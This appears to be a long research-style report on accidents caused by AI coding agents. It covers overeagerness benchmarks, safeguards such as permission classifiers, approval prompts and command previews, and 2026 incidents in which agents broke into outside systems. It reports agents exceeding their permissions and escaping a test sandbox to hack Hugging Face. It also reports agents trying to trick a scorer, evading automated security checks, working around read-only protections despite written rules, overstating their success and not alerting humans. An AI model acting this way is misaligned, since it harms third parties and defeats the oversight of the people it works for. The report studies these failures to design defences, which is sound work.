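| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

A user who looked only at the results would have been satisfied with nearly all of this work. Some of the tasks are flawed, but too few to explain the gap between finishing a task and finishing it safely. A majority of three reviewers judged four of 25 sampled tasks invalid, for example because the supposed harm fell within a reasonable reading of the request. If 16% of the whole set were invalid and all of those tasks had been counted as harm, about half of the valid tasks would still have ended in harm.

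Chen and colleagues describe two related benchmarks that revealed the same kind of gap. SABER detects violations from changes to a project's files and uses language models to judge whether the agent finished the task. UnderSpecBench gives agents incomplete instructions for DevOps (running and updating software services) and uses hand-written rules to separate safe successes from actions that went too far. UnderSpecBench's tasks are closest to the maintenance agent's job.

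### Adding everyday problems to a working task

Researchers can also keep the user's request the same and change the agent's environment. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) built BACKDROP from 618 tasks in nine simulated apps, such as email and payments. Each task has one version with no added problem, one for each suitable problem on its own, and one with all of them together. The correct result is the same in every version of a task, so the researchers can measure how much each problem reduces the agent's performance.

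The four problems are:

- **Authority.** Someone other than the user asks the agent to change part of the task.
- **Injection.** Text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- **Boundary.** Something the agent reads suggests a change in an app that the task does not need.
- **Fault.** A command returns an error that does not say whether the command worked.

Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when the problems appeared together. This figure does not measure accidents alone, because injection is an attack, so the separate results for each problem are more useful here. The unclear error caused the largest loss for weaker models, which failed 34% of the tasks they had previously passed. For the strongest models, requests from other people caused the largest loss, at 55%.

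The unclear error poses the same danger as the repeated deletion in the STPA analysis, because an agent that resends a command without checking may carry it out twice. Agents also overstated their success more often when all the problems were present, in 61.4% of runs, up from 27.4%.

### Why these are not accident rates in real use

An agent's accident rate depends on its mix of jobs, as the example of clean-ups and database moves showed. Benchmark designers choose their own mix of situations, usually ones in which harm is likely, because they learn little from a test that nearly every agent passes.

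Suppose 2% of the maintenance agent's requests involve volumes with confusing names, and the agent deletes the wrong volume in half of those requests and in no others. Its rate of wrong deletions would be 50% on a benchmark made up entirely of such requests, but 1% at the company.

Searching for harmful wordings raises the figure further. If each of ten independent wordings has a 12% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is

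1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

AutoElicit's rounds are not independent, since each builds on the last, but its 72.5% is also the chance that a search succeeds, not the chance that a user's next request causes harm. The harmless runs before the search do not establish how often harm occurs in ordinary use either. If the runs are independent, five with no harm are consistent with a rate of up to 45% for that task.

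VeriHarm-Bench includes only tasks that had led an earlier agent to cause the chosen harm. Qu and colleagues state that SNARE's figures show how often their method can elicit overeager behaviour, not how common that behaviour is. A company therefore should not use "one in five harmless tasks" as an estimate for its own agent.

Benchmarks can also underestimate danger. A typical run starts with a small folder and ends within minutes, so it can miss mistakes that develop over weeks, such as a label that goes out of date. VeriHarm-Bench checks for one harm per task and would miss any other.

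### Continuing real sessions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, try to get closer to ordinary use. They took 100 real sessions of developers working with Claude Code from SWE-Chat, a public collection. A language model picked a natural point to cut each session. Another model, the auditor, then continued the conversation by playing the user and writing the tool outputs, while the model under test played the coding agent. Judges scored only what happened after the cut.

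The team tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three scenarios, which made 900 audits.

| Scenario | What happens | Rate of the unwanted behaviour, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's credentials | The agent's own login fails, and a colleague's working login is in a nearby file | 1–6% |
| Only questions | The user asks how or why, but never requests a change | 6–31% |
| Locked file | The file that the agent has to edit is read-only | 87–94% |

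A general judge also scored overeagerness from 1 to 10. The averages were 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.53 for Kimi K3, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. The typical session therefore showed little overeagerness, even though the researchers were steering it towards trouble. Scores varied more by scenario than by model, and each model had the highest rate in a different scenario, which a single ranking of the three would hide.

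Each rate has a different weakness. The 1–6% rate for misusing a colleague's login may be too low, because the auditor sometimes never revealed the login and those agents had no chance to misuse it. In the question scenario, agents that edited only comments or documentation also counted as going too far, which led a human reviewer to disagree with the judge on three of ten cases. In a clearer case, a user asked how feasible a change was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

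The locked file results are the hardest to interpret, because an agent, like a developer, may reasonably take a read-only error for a fault it should repair. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped trying to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

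This is a better result for written rules than the 2.6 points in OverEager-Bench. The rule in the audits named the exact action, which may be why it worked well for two of the models. The booking company could add "never delete a volume attached to a production server" to its more general instruction to work on staging, but the third model's behaviour is a reason not to rely on that sentence alone.

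### Who decides what the user authorised?

The tests differ in who makes this decision and how.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Environment | Who or what identifies a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverEager-Bench | Experts' scenarios, varied by a program | Real commands on test files | Rules written in advance |
| SNARE | Scenarios assembled from parts, with added pressure | Real commands on test files | Rules written in advance, plus any unexpected file change |
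| AutoElicit | Existing computer tasks, reworded | A working test desktop | Language models, with people checking a sample |
| VeriHarm-Bench | Existing shell tasks, reworded | Real commands on test files | A program that a language model wrote for each task |
| BACKDROP | Existing app tasks with added problems | Simulated apps with working databases | Rules based on the user's request |
| Continuation audits | Real coding sessions | Tool replies written by a language model | A language model with a definition for each scenario |

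Rules give the same answer every time, but someone has to write them before seeing what the agent does. A model can evaluate the whole conversation, but its results may change with its version or instructions. Human reviewers also disagree. Agreement among the three reviewers of VeriHarm-Bench was only 0.54 (kappa), partly because they had to decide what a reasonable user would expect.

Definitions can also exclude accidents. For AutoElicit, Jones and colleagues look for deliberate steps towards a harmful result. They do not count general mistakes, in which an agent understands what the user wants but carries it out badly, such as by clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". The maintenance agent knows that the engineer wants to remove an old copy of staging and is wrong only about which volume that is, so AutoElicit might leave out the mistaken deletion. OverEager-Bench would include it because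 its definition depends on the action and its effect, not on why the agent acted.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use. Lim and Neo searched 900 audits for signs that the model suspected a test and found five in which it seemed unsure whether the situation was real. No model said outright that it was being tested. The same search flagged one of 100 real sessions, so by this measure models were no more suspicious in the audits than in ordinary work.

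A language model also compared transcripts and picked the more realistic one. When compared with a separate set of real sessions, the continued sessions were chosen 42% of the time, and the real sessions they came from were chosen 43% of the time. Sessions the auditor invented from the beginning were chosen only 29% of the time. This supports using real sessions, though the comparison used only ten of them.

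The search would miss a model that noticed the test but did not mention it. The sessions also contained a few clues that this was a test. Kimi K3 raised the possibility that the locked file was part of a test and remarked that one code looked fake. All the sessions had begun with Claude Code, so each model was continuing another model's work.

The conversations in the continuation audits were realistic, but the computer was not, because a language model wrote the results of every command, as in ToolEmu. Commands in OverEager-Bench do have real effects, but an agent may suspect a trap when a five-file folder contains the only copy of some production credentials.

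### How quickly do the results go out of date?

Every published rate was measured on a particular model and product version, either of which could change within weeks. OverEager-Bench, for example, used Claude Code 2.1.117. On VeriHarm-Bench, the rate of harm fell from 72.0% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 56.2% with Claude Opus 5, so a company that upgraded between the two would have had an outdated estimate of its risk.

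Comparisons over time also need to use the same test. OpenHands was overeager in 4.5% of runs with GLM-4.6 on OverEager-Bench and in 57.2% with GLM-5 on SNARE. The model and the nudges changed and the rule became broader, so nobody can attribute the increase to the model.

Keeping the tasks fixed solves that problem, but developers can train new models on the public scenarios. The models may then improve on those scenarios without becoming more careful elsewhere. To avoid this, researchers can generate new tasks with VeriHarm-Bench's method and draw new sessions for continuation audits, but the new results are harder to compare with the old ones.

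### A test for the maintenance agent

The booking company can avoid some of these problems by testing its own agent. It knows which requests its engineers make, and it can decide what those requests authorise.

1. The team builds a copy of the cloud account with invented bookings, a false production volume and its own token. Nothing in the copy can reach the real account.
2. It collects past requests, including routine ones, and records how often each type occurs.
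3. It runs each request in matched versions. One version has clear volume names and another has unclear ones. Other pairs add or remove the staging rule, or make a command return an unclear error.
4. After each run, a program checks that the production volume and its backups still exist. The provider's log shows every call that the agent sent, including calls that failed.
5. The team repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

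Suppose the agent deletes the production volume in 6 of 200 runs with unclear names and in none of 200 with clear ones. If unclear names come up in 1 of 50 real sessions, they would cause about 6 deletions in 10,000 sessions, six times the rate used in the fault tree for all unrequested deletions. The result for clear names is much weaker evidence because, by the rule of three, the deletion rate could still be as high as 1.5%, even if every run were independent.

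## Which safeguards does an accident analysis lead to?

The booking company cannot remove every reason why its agent might choose the wrong volume. It can still keep a wrong choice from becoming a permanent loss, because the mistaken deletion needs five things to happen in order:

1. The agent's list of volumes includes the production volume.
2. The agent takes that volume for an old copy of staging.
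3. The agent sends a deletion call with a token that permits it.
4. The cloud provider erases the volume immediately.
5. The backups disappear with it.

Each safeguard in the table breaks one of these links. Some act before the agent gives a command, some as it gives the command, and some afterwards.

| When it acts | Safeguard | Link it breaks | Does it also stop an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
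| Before | Separate cloud accounts for staging and production | 1 | Yes, if the attacker gets into only the staging account |
| Before | A token that works only on staging | 3 | Yes, because a thief who steals it cannot touch production |
| Before | No production credentials within the agent's reach | 3 | Yes, because an intruder on the server finds none to steal |
| At the command | A preview of what the command would destroy | 2 | Sometimes. It can alert an honest engineer to an injected command |
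| At the command | Approval by a person or a program | 3 | Sometimes, if the approver recognises the attack |
| After | Delayed deletion | 4 | Partly. The company gains time to notice and cancel |
| After | Snapshots and backups that the agent cannot reach | 5 | Yes for destruction, no for theft |

### Limits in place before the agent acts

The first three safeguards don't depend on anyone making a good decision at the critical moment. If staging and production are in separate accounts, the production volume never appears in the agent's list, so the agent can't choose it by mistake. If they share an account but the agent's token only works on staging, the agent can still choose the wrong volume, but the call fails.

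A failed call is also an obstacle, and the PocketOS agent responded to an obstacle by searching for another credential. As well as narrowing the token, the booking company therefore has to remove production credentials from old scripts and settings files on the agent's server.

Some jobs do need production access. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes PORTICO, a system that issues a token for one subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends. An agent given permission to change live bookings on Monday would then no longer have it during a clean-up on Tuesday. However, none of the access-control papers in that survey deals with agents that go too far during harmless tasks, so these controls are mostly untested against accidents.

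Narrow permissions can also stop legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares language models that choose permissions for each task. RoBERTa-large withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but it left more risk from unnecessary permissions. The booking company has only a few kinds of job, so an engineer could set the permissions for each by hand.

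### Why a written rule is weaker than an enforced limit

The maintenance agent already has a written rule to stay on staging. Such rules are easy to add, and they can express distinctions that a token cannot, such as "remove only bookings that the guest cancelled". But the model that has to follow the rule is also the one that might make the mistake, so Doshi and colleagues want a separate program to enforce limits.

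In the continuation audits, a written prohibition stopped two models from tampering with a read-only file but did not fully stop Kimi K3. Lim and Neo also found that, with the rule, the average score for general overeagerness fell from 1.75 to 1.15 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 1.79 to 1.26 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but rose slightly for Kimi, from 1.78 to 1.89. In one audit, Kimi broke the rule, reread it, and only then left the file alone, which would have been too late if it had deleted the file.

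The two results with no violations are encouraging, but each comes from only 100 audits, so by the rule of three, the true violation rates could still be up to 3%. The written rule was also easier to follow in these audits because an error message told each agent that the file was read-only. An agent that mistakes production for staging gets no such warning, so it could delete the live bookings while believing that it was obeying the rule.

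*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Techzine draws the same lesson from PocketOS: safety rules in prompts do not work as enforceable controls.

### Approval fatigue

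An approval prompt enforces a stop, but the protection depends on whether someone reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

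The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a live database. Anthropic sells the automatic alternative to these prompts. But research by others also suggests people stop looking closely.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews in which 400 repeat reviewers assessed code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into detailed comments. The typical change did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects. A higher approval rate alone doesn't show that more bad changes got through, and reviewers may partly have learned when agents deserve trust.

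Careful people also get tired of approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough to make people check. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

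### Should people approve only irreversible actions?

A common reply is that teams should reserve approval prompts for actions that nobody can undo. If the maintenance agent runs 200 commands a day and only two delete a volume, an engineer has time to read those two requests properly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach, widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time. Restarting a service again can often fix a bad restart, whereas deleting a code branch changes the repository itself. For some classes, a person must always authorise the action, however good the agent's record is.

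A short record of clean approvals, like a short run of clean tests, is weak evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Approvals also only show how the agent performs while a person is checking it, when the team wants to know how it performs unsupervised.

It is less certain that people read rare prompts carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused to approve fell from 17% to 5%, which suggests that fewer prompts would help. But even early on, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands.

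Yan's experiment gives another reason for doubt. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including deletion and spending.

The second group saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but was not stricter. It let through 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, including 17 of 29 requests to permanently delete an old timesheet. Some participants may have been happy with the extra help, and no real data was at stake.

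The content of the confirmation prompt probably matters as well. "Delete volume 7f3?" gives an engineer nothing to check. A useful prompt would show that the volume is attached to the production server, holds 52,000 bookings, changed two minutes ago, and contains the only backups. An engineer expecting an old copy of staging would have a reason to stop. The cloud provider should generate these details from its own records, because a description from the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

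### Automatic permission classifiers

A permission classifier is a program, usually built on a language model, that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic made the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, and edit files within its project, without a check, since developers can usually reverse those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. Its quick first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders anything flagged. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

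The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. However, the classifier also cannot trace where a name in a command came from, so it treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised until the user confirms them. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name. Auto mode would block that action, which is very similar to the mistaken deletion.

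Published error rates for auto mode vary enormously.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real sessions of Anthropic employees: 52 overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not tested |
| Ambiguous requests, all 253 actions that changed something | 81.0% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous requests, only the 160 actions that the classifier examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |

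The first two rows are Anthropic's own results. The first row covers only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the blast radius or the risk level was not. They stress that their results do not contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose harder cases than those in ordinary traffic. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since their test in April 2026. Still, "free space for the staging database" is an ambiguous request of this kind, so the booking company should not assume that the 11% or 17% applies to its agent.

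Needless blocks matter too, because annoyed users may turn a safeguard off. At 200 commands a day, a needless-block rate of 0.4% means less than one a day, while a rate of 31.9% would mean more than 60.

Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still misses 11% and says he would prefer agents that have no access to harmful tools or data. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

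### Approving a command by its consequences

Most automatic approvers judge a command by its text, which may reveal little about its effect. Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove temporary files, and the agent runs the project's clean-up command, "make clean". In one project, that command deletes only files that the developer can regenerate, but in another, where the clean-up instructions are badly written, it deletes the source code.

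Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, propose a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, a closed-off environment with no network access in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there, records what happens, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted network connections, output, and any reading of credentials. For small text files, it shows what changed.
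4. A separate language model reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The researchers tested Caper on 682 shell tasks from the SABER benchmark. Of these, 407 involve no attacker. Either the agent can make a mistake with a reasonable request, or the user asks for something that the state of the project makes dangerous. They also built a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, with 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user wants but also destroys an unrelated file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always an error.

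| System | SABER: ended in harm | SABER: finished safely | YoloFS-Ext: ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext: safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which leaves the agent to undo its own changes | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

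Caper had the lowest rate of harm on SABER, and its two versions had the lowest rates on YoloFS-Ext. The auto mode row does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it, because the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier. Caper used the same model, so the comparison is fair.

The effects report made the approver more selective. Without it, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. When the model had to predict a command's effects from the files, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the report, a weaker approver blocked far fewer twins, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

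The results for YoloFS suggest that the agent should not judge its own changes. The agent saw a summary of what each command had done and could reverse the changes. In 36 of the 102 dangerous runs it never reversed any, and 33 of those 36 runs ended in harm.

Caper's approval took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Model fees rose from $0.006 per task without approval to about $0.019 with it. Caper also left more work unfinished. On SABER, the share of tasks finished safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, and the agent declined or paused about twice as often. Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of these tasks, but the agent could usually look for another approach without interrupting a person.

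SABER's data-destruction category is the most relevant to the booking company, and Caper had no clear advantage over auto mode in that category. Harm occurred in 14.3% of those tasks with Caper, 13.0% with auto mode and 27.3% with no approval. Each system ran every task only once, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to Caper.

The larger problem for the maintenance agent is that a container snapshot cannot reverse a change in a remote service, so Wu and colleagues disable the network. The report would therefore list the call to delete a volume as an attempted connection, but not which bookings the call would erase. To judge a cloud command by its consequences, the company would need a preview from its provider or a realistic copy of the cloud account to test it in.

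### Delays, snapshots and backups

The remaining safeguards are for cases where a bad command has gone through. Delayed deletion hides a volume immediately but erases it later, as with Railway's 48-hour window. The hotels would lose access to the booking service and complain, and an engineer could restore the volume within minutes. The delay is less useful for a volume that nobody uses every day, such as an archive, unless the provider also notifies a person.

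A snapshot records the state of a system at one moment, so that engineers can roll the system back to it. The *Balkanization* survey describes DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed and can record or restore an agent's environment in a few milliseconds. At that speed, the maintenance program could take a snapshot before every risky command, but it must store the snapshot somewhere the command cannot reach.

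Rolling back also discards good changes. If the company restores last night's copy at noon, it loses the morning's bookings. An independent backup is still worth having because it reduced the expected losses in the fault tree so much, but engineers need to practise restoring it.

Recovery works for both accidents and attacks when the harm is destruction, such as a deleted guest list that the company can restore. It does little once someone has disclosed data, because the company can't make a stranger forget what was on the list.

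### Where safety and security conflict

Security teams want to revoke a credential as soon as they suspect that someone has stolen it. Suppose they revoke the maintenance agent's token while it is moving the bookings to a new volume. Half the bookings are then on each volume, and the agent can neither finish the move nor undo it. A short-lived token that expires during a slow copy has the same effect. In STPA's terms, revocation is itself a command that can be unsafe at the wrong time.

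The company should still revoke a stolen token, but it can design the job so that an interruption does no harm. The live service keeps using the old volume until the new copy is complete and checked, and the program deletes the old volume last. When a token is due to expire, the program can renew it until the job reaches a safe stopping point. A separate recovery program could also have its own credential to reverse a half-finished move, though the company would then have another credential to protect.

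Each backup makes the bookings easier to recover, but it is also another place from which someone could steal guests' details. Delayed deletion has the same drawback, since data that a guest has asked the company to erase stays on the disk for another 48 hours. Records kept for safety can also leak secrets, so Caper's reports give the type of any credential it detects in a command's output but never the value.

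Encryption and strict limits on who can read the backups reduce the exposure. The company also has to decide how long to keep each backup. If it keeps seven nightly copies and the agent has been saving empty files for eight nights, none of the copies is usable. Keeping a month of copies would protect against that failure, but a thief who got into the backup account could read details that the live service had deleted weeks earlier.

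## If an agent breaks into a system unprompted, is that an accident or an attack?

In several incidents in 2026, an AI agent working on a legitimately assigned task entered a computer system, or changed something in it, without permission and without being told to. These incidents resemble neither the maintenance agent deleting the wrong volume by mistake nor a thief stealing the agent's token on purpose.

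### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an environment that should have had no open internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this kind of work. The agents got out of the environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

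In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident to several conditions that occurred together. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. About 22% of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents also rarely gave up, and they were more likely to find the board and join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

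Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent obtained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model that did most of the hacking.

The agents ran code in Hugging Face's live service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also damaged OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and stopped the test, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model.

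### What were the agents after?

At OpenAI's invitation, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' behaviour for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

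Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main apparent motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They used a language model to sort the reasons that 100 agents wrote as they joined the attack. Of the 100 agents, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main reason for around 60% and solutions for roughly 30%, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

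The attack also depended on a false belief. The agents had already found an unintended way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject answers obtained that way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking Hugging Face.

Fortune also wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may be right that the agent had no destructive intent, but the agents' written reasoning often described the attack as outside their task. One agent acknowledged this and carried on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to join because it judged the activity malicious. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six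 transcripts, and none did so.

The agents' written reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because they wrote it before they acted. But it may not reflect what produced their actions. There were also far too many long transcripts for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The researchers warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

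### Medicare, Anthropic and a gym class

On 18 June an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent asked for data, was refused, and then got into an old portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent accessed no personal health records.

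OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a general address. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and called the access accidental. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. In November the government said it would make reporting such incidents compulsory and set up a regulator that can impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

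Information Age reports that Anthropic has also seen misaligned agents hack other organisations' websites. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face break-in and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

The smallest case happened during ordinary use, when a user in Australia asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency presents the case as an example of goal misalignment, in which an agent does what the user asked in a way the user did not approve (ASD, 2026).

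### Which word fits?

No person intended these losses, so all the cases count as accidents. But Hugging Face had to respond as it would to a human intruder, by shutting the agents out and replacing stolen credentials. Willison (2026) uses both words in the title *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI accepts that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident.

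NIST's four threat sources do not settle the question either, because none of them covers working software that breaks into a system unprompted.

For a threat modeller, the label "accident" or "attack" matters less than the assumptions behind it. Suppose the booking company gives the maintenance agent a token that works only on staging, and the cloud provider refuses the agent's call to delete a volume. The team can model the agent in at least four ways, and what they expect it to do next depends on which they choose.

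### A faulty component

On this view, the agent is like a pump or a sensor that sometimes gives the wrong output. After the refusal it will repeat the call, stop or report an error, and testers can measure how often it does each.

The best argument for this view is that the Hugging Face incident had ordinary technical causes, which engineers can fix without a theory of the agent's aims. OpenAI can remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding shortcuts. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it also found that using the instructions and surrounding program of its coding product could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside systems during the test to less than 1% of its earlier level.

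The favoured safeguards are more testing, retraining and spare copies of important data. However, redundant components help most when they fail independently, and the agents did not fail independently. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. A component also does not normally look for another way in when its access is blocked.

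### A careless insider

A careless insider is an employee with legitimate access who knows the rules but breaks them to get a job done, for example by borrowing a colleague's login when locked out of a system. This model predicts that the maintenance agent will look for a quicker route after the refusal, especially under pressure, but that clear rules and supervision will often stop it from doing so.

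The strongest support for this view is the agents' reasoning, which shows an awareness of limits and occasional restraint. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Yet it was going to send the email from a system the agents had already broken into. People who have grown used to small violations can be similarly inconsistent.

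A team that thinks of the agent as a careless clerk will write specific rules, narrow its permissions, supervise it, and give it an acceptable way to report that a job can't be done. The comparison fails on skill and numbers, because a careless clerk does not find a previously unknown flaw in commercial software or recruit hundreds of colleagues within hours. A clerk may also fear dismissal, and in a group of 700 people somebody would probably have told a manager.

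### An adversary, for planning purposes

Security engineers can treat the agent as an attacker without claiming that it is one. They assume that after the refusal it will try every route it can and hide what it has done, and they design barriers that would hold if it did.

The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require knowing the agent's motive. The same isolation protects Hugging Face whether an agent is after answers, a scorer or money. OpenAI drew a similar lesson for its own systems, and now advises organisations to assume that models may find unknown flaws and attack the security controls themselves, and never to rely on a single control. The safeguards that follow from this advice are strict isolation, several independent barriers, constant monitoring, and logs that the agent can't alter.

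Wijk and colleagues found that agents often planned how to deceive the automatic scorer and evade automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly planned how to avoid detection by people. This is evidence against the adversary model as a description of these agents, but the model can still serve as a planning rule because a worst case need not be typical.

Planning for an adversary has drawbacks. A team that treats the maintenance agent as hostile would refuse it all access to production, including for jobs that need it. The team may also overlook easy ways to make bad behaviour less likely. For example, a team expecting an enemy would have little reason to look for impossible tasks, yet removing them might have prevented much of the activity in July.

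### One controller in a badly constrained system

STPA treats the agent as one of several controllers, along with the engineers, the monitoring tools and the managers who can stop a test. What happens after the refusal then depends on what the agent learns from the error message, whether it has a safe alternative, and whether anyone notices its next move.

The history of the incident supports this view. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for the response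 understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The false belief about the scorer and the slow response are also the kinds of causes that STPA is used to find. The systems study of loss of control had already identified slow response as a way for oversight to fail.

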